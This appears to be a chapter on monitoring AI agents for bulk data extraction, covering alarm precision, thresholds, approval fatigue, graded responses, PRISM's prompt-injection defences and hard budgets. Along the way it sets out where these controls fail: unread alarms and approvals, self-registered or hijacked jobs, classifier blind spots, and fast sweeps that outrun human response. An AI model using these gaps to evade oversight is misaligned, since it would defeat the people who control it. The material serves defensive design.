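A monitor will flag some legitimate sessions and miss some extraction. Better software can't eliminate both mistakes, because an auditor's agent and a thief's agent can leave identical logs. A company can choose which mistake to make more often, and that choice depends heavily on how rare extraction is.

### Precision when extraction is rare

Suppose a service runs agents for many companies and handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are extractions. Its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the 10 extractions, along with 1% of the other 99,990 sessions, or about 1,000. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are in fact extraction, is

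9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

An analyst who opens an alarm therefore has about a 1 in 100 chance of finding a theft. Improving the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alarm every ten days. Precision improves only when the false positive rate falls:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
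| 0.01% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

People who hear that a test is "99% accurate" tend to forget how rare the condition being tested for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

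Axelsson considers a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it catches every intrusion with a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

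Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare monitors. A monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% of the service's sessions correctly, compared with 99% for the monitor that catches almost every theft.

A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to achieve. ELICIT, the insider-detection system, had a rate of 1.5%, which is 150 times higher. If a monitor tests every request separately and a session has 25 requests, the rate for each request has to be about 0.0004%. To be 95% confident that a monitor meets the target, testers would need about 30,000 legitimate sessions without a false alarm. Chitan's test of Session Risk Memory included only 40.

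The support desk handles 40 sessions a day. If 1 in 10,000 is an extraction and the monitor's false positive rate is 1%, the desk can expect about 100 false alarms for each extraction. Staff would deal with false alarms for an average of 250 days before seeing a real one, and by then they might have stopped checking the alarms.

Real alarm queues can have lower precision than the example. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a security operations centre, a company team that reviews security alarms. It received between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, and 0.01% of them came from true attacks, a precision a hundred times lower than in the example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports the same figure for one large centre, probably the same one, and concludes that Axelsson's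 constraint still applies.

Another 49% of the centre's alarms were correct matches that had a legitimate business explanation. Bulk extraction monitors will produce many alarms of this kind. For example, a monitor that flags a database migration has correctly detected an agent reading every record, but the agent has a legitimate reason to do so.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to get fewer false alarms is to raise the threshold. Suppose the service compares two thresholds for the number of distinct records in a session, with these invented results:

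| Alarm threshold | Legitimate jobs flagged a day | Extractions flagged a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 records | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 records | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |

The higher threshold eliminates four-fifths of the false alarms but misses five more extractions. Precision roughly doubles but is still poor, because legitimate bulk jobs can be larger than thefts. For example, a migration of 200,000 records would exceed both thresholds.

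Registration works better here. Suppose the companies register 95% of these legitimate jobs beforehand, and the monitor exempts them. With a 500-record threshold, the monitor then flags 25 legitimate jobs and the same 9 extractions, so precision rises to 26%. At 5,000 records, it flags 5 legitimate jobs and 4 extractions, so precision is 44%. These figures assume no thief's session is registered.

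But a thief who registers the theft as a job, or takes over a registered job, no longer triggers the alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that exemptions also tend to accumulate in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding suspicious events in computer logs. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, such as one for a backup program that legitimately reads a whole disk. Over the nine years studied, maintainers added exclusions on 1,642 occasions and withdrew them on 304. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years.

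Each exclusion may have been sensible when somebody added it. Removing one requires knowing why it exists and whether anything still depends on it, but nobody is responsible for finding out. Maintainers removed exclusions no faster when the rule was the collection's only protection against a technique. Many exclusions were also easy to satisfy. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any ordinary program with a suitable filename.

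The study covers a public collection, and a company may manage its own list more carefully. The study also used a program to identify exclusions, and about 83% of them were correctly identified when checked by hand. Even with these limits, the study is a good reason not to exempt a job with a permanent entry such as "finance audit: ignore".

A safer registration has a scope and a ceiling, like a well-written declared purpose. The monitor keeps counting during the job and raises an alarm at the first record or field beyond those limits. The exemption expires when the approved hours end. The registration should also be signed, as FactGate's grants are, so that an agent can't exempt itself.

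Ceilings also cause some false alarms. The register covers 95% of jobs, or 475 a day, and if 2% of those exceed their ceilings for legitimate reasons, analysts get about 10 more alarms a day. A ceiling also gives little protection against a thief who takes over a job approved to read the whole table.

### The expected cost of a mistake

To choose between thresholds, the service has to weigh false alarms against missed extractions. If F is the number of false alarms a day, M the number of missed extractions, and C_F and C_M the cost of each, the expected daily cost is

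F × C_F + M × C_M

The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. In the example, a threshold of 500 records costs 500 × C_F + 1 × C_M, and one of 5,000 costs 100 × C_F + 6 × C_M. The lower threshold is better if a missed extraction costs more than 80 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio falls to 4 if 95% of legitimate jobs are on the register.

The same reasoning applies to one session. If p is the probability that a session is an extraction, an alarm is worthwhile when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, or

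p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 of an analyst's time and a missed extraction costs $50,000. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the probability of extraction is above 0.1%, so even the monitor with 1% precision would pay for itself. Its 1,000 false alarms a day cost $50,000, and the 9.9 extractions it catches would have cost $495,000.

This calculation assumes that somebody investigates every alarm. At half an hour each, 1,010 alarms take 505 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people. A team of five analysts could investigate 80 alarms a day. If they chose alarms at random, they would find fewer than one of the ten extractions on average. A less sensitive monitor with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.05% would produce 56 alarms a day. The five analysts could investigate them all and find six extractions.

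*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

Waiting for more evidence can greatly improve precision. If the service acted only on sessions that triggered two independent alarms, each with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 9.8 extractions and 10 legitimate sessions a day. But alarms about the same session are rarely independent, since a legitimate migration shows several signs of a sweep at once. An extraction also continues while the monitor waits for a second alarm.

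### Why the costs are hard to estimate

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats alarm review as a decision in which a missed attack and a needless investigation do different amounts of harm, though both amounts are hard to quantify.

The $50 covers only the analyst's time. A false alarm that stops the support agent also keeps a customer waiting, and one that stops a migration may leave the company with two incomplete databases. Checks can slow honest work even when they raise no alarm, as FactGate's do. Each false alarm also makes people less likely to take the next alarm seriously, and nobody records this effect.

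The cost of a missed extraction varies even more, depending on how many records the agent took, how sensitive they are and whether they left the company. If a false alarm costs $50, a potential loss of $5,000 would justify an alarm when the probability of extraction is 1%, while a potential loss of $5 million would justify one at 0.001%. The company also can't be sure how often extraction happens, because it can count only the cases it has found.

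A company may not need precise figures to choose a threshold, though. At $50 per false alarm, the lower of the two thresholds is better if a missed extraction costs more than $4,000, or more than $200 once the companies have registered most of their large jobs. A company that can't tell whether a theft would cost $20,000 or $2 million can still choose the lower threshold, provided it has enough analysts. With registration, that threshold produces 34 alarms a day, or about 17 hours of work.

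The formula also assigns zero loss to a detected extraction, although the agent has taken at least 500 records by the time the alarm goes off. A cumulative sum test can sometimes raise the alarm much earlier, but the agent can keep reading records until somebody responds.

### Ignored alarms

Axelsson expected operators to ignore a detector whose alarms were usually false. Nobody had tested this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that if half of all alarms were false, most operators would stop trusting the system.

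Recent surveys find that security teams leave many alarms unread:

- Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports a survey of 300 security professionals in mid-2025. They estimated that 46% of alarms were false positives and that 42% went uninvestigated.
- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey of 250 security professionals by Prophet Security. On average, 28% of alarms went uninvestigated. 60% of respondents said that an alarm nobody investigated had later become a serious incident.
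- Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace with their alarms, and writes that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations.

Microsoft and Prophet Security both sell products to security teams, and the figures are respondents' estimates. The surveys also cover security alarms in general, not alarms about agents. Still, respondents in both surveys reported that a large share of alarms goes unread. If analysts skip 42% of alarms at random, they will read alarms for only 57% of extractions, even if the monitor detects 99% of them.

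Instead of reading alarms at random, analysts could start with the riskiest and continue until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that ranks alarms by risk in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. An alarm's score can depend on its severity, how many other alarms the same user or computer has caused recently, how varied those alarms are, and how rare or irregular that type of alarm is.

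In eight sets of alarms, the best combination ranked a true alarm above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. With 1,000 false alarms in the queue, an average true alarm would have about 80 false ones ahead of it instead of 280. Even then, five analysts who can read 80 alarms a day would miss many of the true ones.

The ranking may work less well for bulk extraction than for other attacks. Part of it is based on the assumption that an attack causes several types of alarm at irregular times, while a harmless fault repeats the same one. A sweep of the customer table could cause the same alarm at regular intervals, so these parts of the score would lower its rank, although the count of recent alarms would raise it.

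### Approvals without scrutiny

A company can also make the agent ask a person for permission, but people can become as careless about requests as about alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove users approve prompts without reading them.

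An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The company's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews commands automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands.

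Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful at their own jobs. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the testers had no more at stake early in a session than later.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the approval prompts contributed because they showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

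Making a support agent ask permission for each page of 50 customers would therefore be a poor safeguard, because a full sweep would generate 4,000 nearly identical requests. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that they read the plans.

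The support desk could ask once, when the total becomes unusual, and include the total in the request: "This task has read 1,000 customers' records, compared with 20 for an ordinary task."

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the choice between approval methods as a trade-off between fatigue and security. The only method claimed to do well on both is risk-adaptive screening, which interrupts the user only for risky actions. The paper found no product that used it, but auto mode seems to fit.

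Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates of an earlier version of auto mode. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A second, slower check of the blocked actions reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The sample included only 52 unauthorised actions.

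When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore requires one retry instead of half an hour of a person's time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. A company that can't reduce the number of false alarms can use the same approach to reduce C_F, the cost of each one.

The classifier in that version would not help much against bulk reading. The system allowed Claude Code to read files without running the classifier. The classifier did check calls to outside tools, such as a customer database, but it didn't receive the replies, so it couldn't count the records in them.

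### Graded responses

A monitor that can only allow or stop a session needs one threshold for every purpose. If it can respond in several ways, it can start with mild measures on weak evidence. The support desk might use these invented limits:

| Distinct records in the session | Response | Effect on an honest session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Log the session for later review | None |
| 200 | Slow the agent to 10 new records a minute | A delay |
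| 500 | Ask for a purpose | Somebody has to write and check a reason |
| 1,000 | Require a manager's approval | The work waits for the manager |
| 2,000 | Stop | The work needs a new registration |

The billing investigation with 130 log entries would be logged but not delayed. A sweep at full speed would reach 200 records in 4 seconds and, without the slowdown, 1,000 records 16 seconds later. At 10 records a minute, the last 800 take 80 minutes, which gives a person time to look at the session.

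The expected-cost rule explains why the steps come in this order. Suppose stopping a session costs $500 if the session is honest and prevents a $50,000 loss if it is not. Stopping is then worthwhile when the probability of extraction is above about 1%. If a delay costs $5 in an honest session and prevents half the loss in a dishonest one, it is worthwhile above 0.02%. The company can therefore justify delaying many sessions that it should not stop.

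Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a system with graded responses for OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. PRISM looks mainly for prompt injection, where text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. When PRISM finds something suspicious in a prompt or a tool's reply, it adds to a risk score for the session. As the score rises, PRISM takes stronger measures:

1. It adds a warning to the agent's prompt, telling it not to obey instructions in web pages or tool results.
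2. It blocks high-risk tools.
3. It stops the agent from creating helper agents.

A separate score for the conversation can block outgoing messages. If the program that scans tool replies fails, PRISM adds a limited amount of risk instead of blocking the agent outright, so the failure doesn't stop all work.

Risk in PRISM also decays, because each entry expires after a limited time. Suppose each suspicious event adds 10 points for an hour, and PRISM blocks high-risk tools at 40 points (these figures are invented). An agent that reads one suspicious page in the morning is back to zero an hour later. With an event every 10 minutes, the score builds up to about 60 and the session loses its high-risk tools. With an event every 30 minutes, the score stays at about 20 however long the session lasts. Li acknowledges that detecting gradual escalation depends on how long entries last.

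The support desk could let its suspicion score decay over time, since a strange page from last week is weak evidence about today's session. Letting the record count decay makes less sense, because records an agent copied last week are still in the copy. The desk could instead keep that count for the whole task and track each employee's total over a longer period.

In a preliminary test of 80 cases, the full PRISM system blocked 95.5% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 13.9%. These figures provide little evidence about session memory. Without the part that applies fixed rules to tool calls, such as a list of forbidden tools, the system blocked only 54.5% of attacks. The difference is 18 attacks, the same number as in the set of tool abuse cases, all of which the fixed rules handled correctly.

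The remaining cases test PRISM over several steps. Based on Li's totals, PRISM blocked 24 of the 26 attacks and wrongly blocked 5 of the 21 harmless cases (24%). Some of the harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as training material that quotes an attack, so ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms. Li has not yet tested the system with risk accumulation switched off, which would show how much the session score adds. None of the cases tested bulk reading.

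### Hard budgets and alarms

A hard budget refuses further records once the total reaches a limit. An alarm lets the agent continue while somebody investigates. If the alarm goes off at T records, the agent reads r new records a minute and a person takes d minutes to stop it, the loss is about

T + r × d

Suppose both limits are 500 records and a person needs 15 minutes to respond:

| Speed of extraction | Loss with a hard budget | Loss with an alarm |
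|---|---|---|
| 5 records a minute | 500 | 575 |
| 3,000 records a minute | 500 | 45,500 |

The alarm works almost as well as the budget against the slow extraction, and it doesn't block anyone's legitimate work. For the fast extraction, the time it takes someone to respond matters far more than the threshold. Lowering the alarm threshold from 5,000 records to 500 gives the company only 90 seconds' more notice, but if the person who responds to alarms is at lunch for an hour, the agent can copy nearly the whole table.

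A hard budget also works without anyone deciding whether the session is a theft, so its protection doesn't depend on precision or on an analyst reading every alarm. But it protects only within the unit it covers, and an agent can still take data up to the limit.

The budget can also block legitimate work. If a billing fault affected 600 customers, a budget of 500 would leave 100 of them out of the investigation. A legitimate task may exceed its budget only slightly, as Wu's reporting task did when it went 1.8% over its FactGate budget. The company can let a manager raise the budget, but a manager who gets frequent requests may approve them carelessly.

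The choice between a hard budget and an alarm depends on whether the company can undo the harm. Nobody can reliably retrieve stolen customer records, which favours a budget. In a hospital, a refusal might delay a patient's treatment, so an alarm and a later review are usually safer when a clinician opens an unexpected record. The hospital could still set a hard budget for an agent that prepares monthly statistics, since a late report wouldn't harm patients.

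A company can use both an alarm at 500 records and a hard budget of 2,000. Legitimate jobs between the two limits can finish while somebody checks them, and no unregistered session can take more than 2,000 records. But a sweep at full speed goes from 500 to 2,000 records in 30 seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene. Slowing the agent to 50 records a minute after the alarm would stretch this to half an hour, and would delay a legitimate investigation of 600 customers by 2 minutes.
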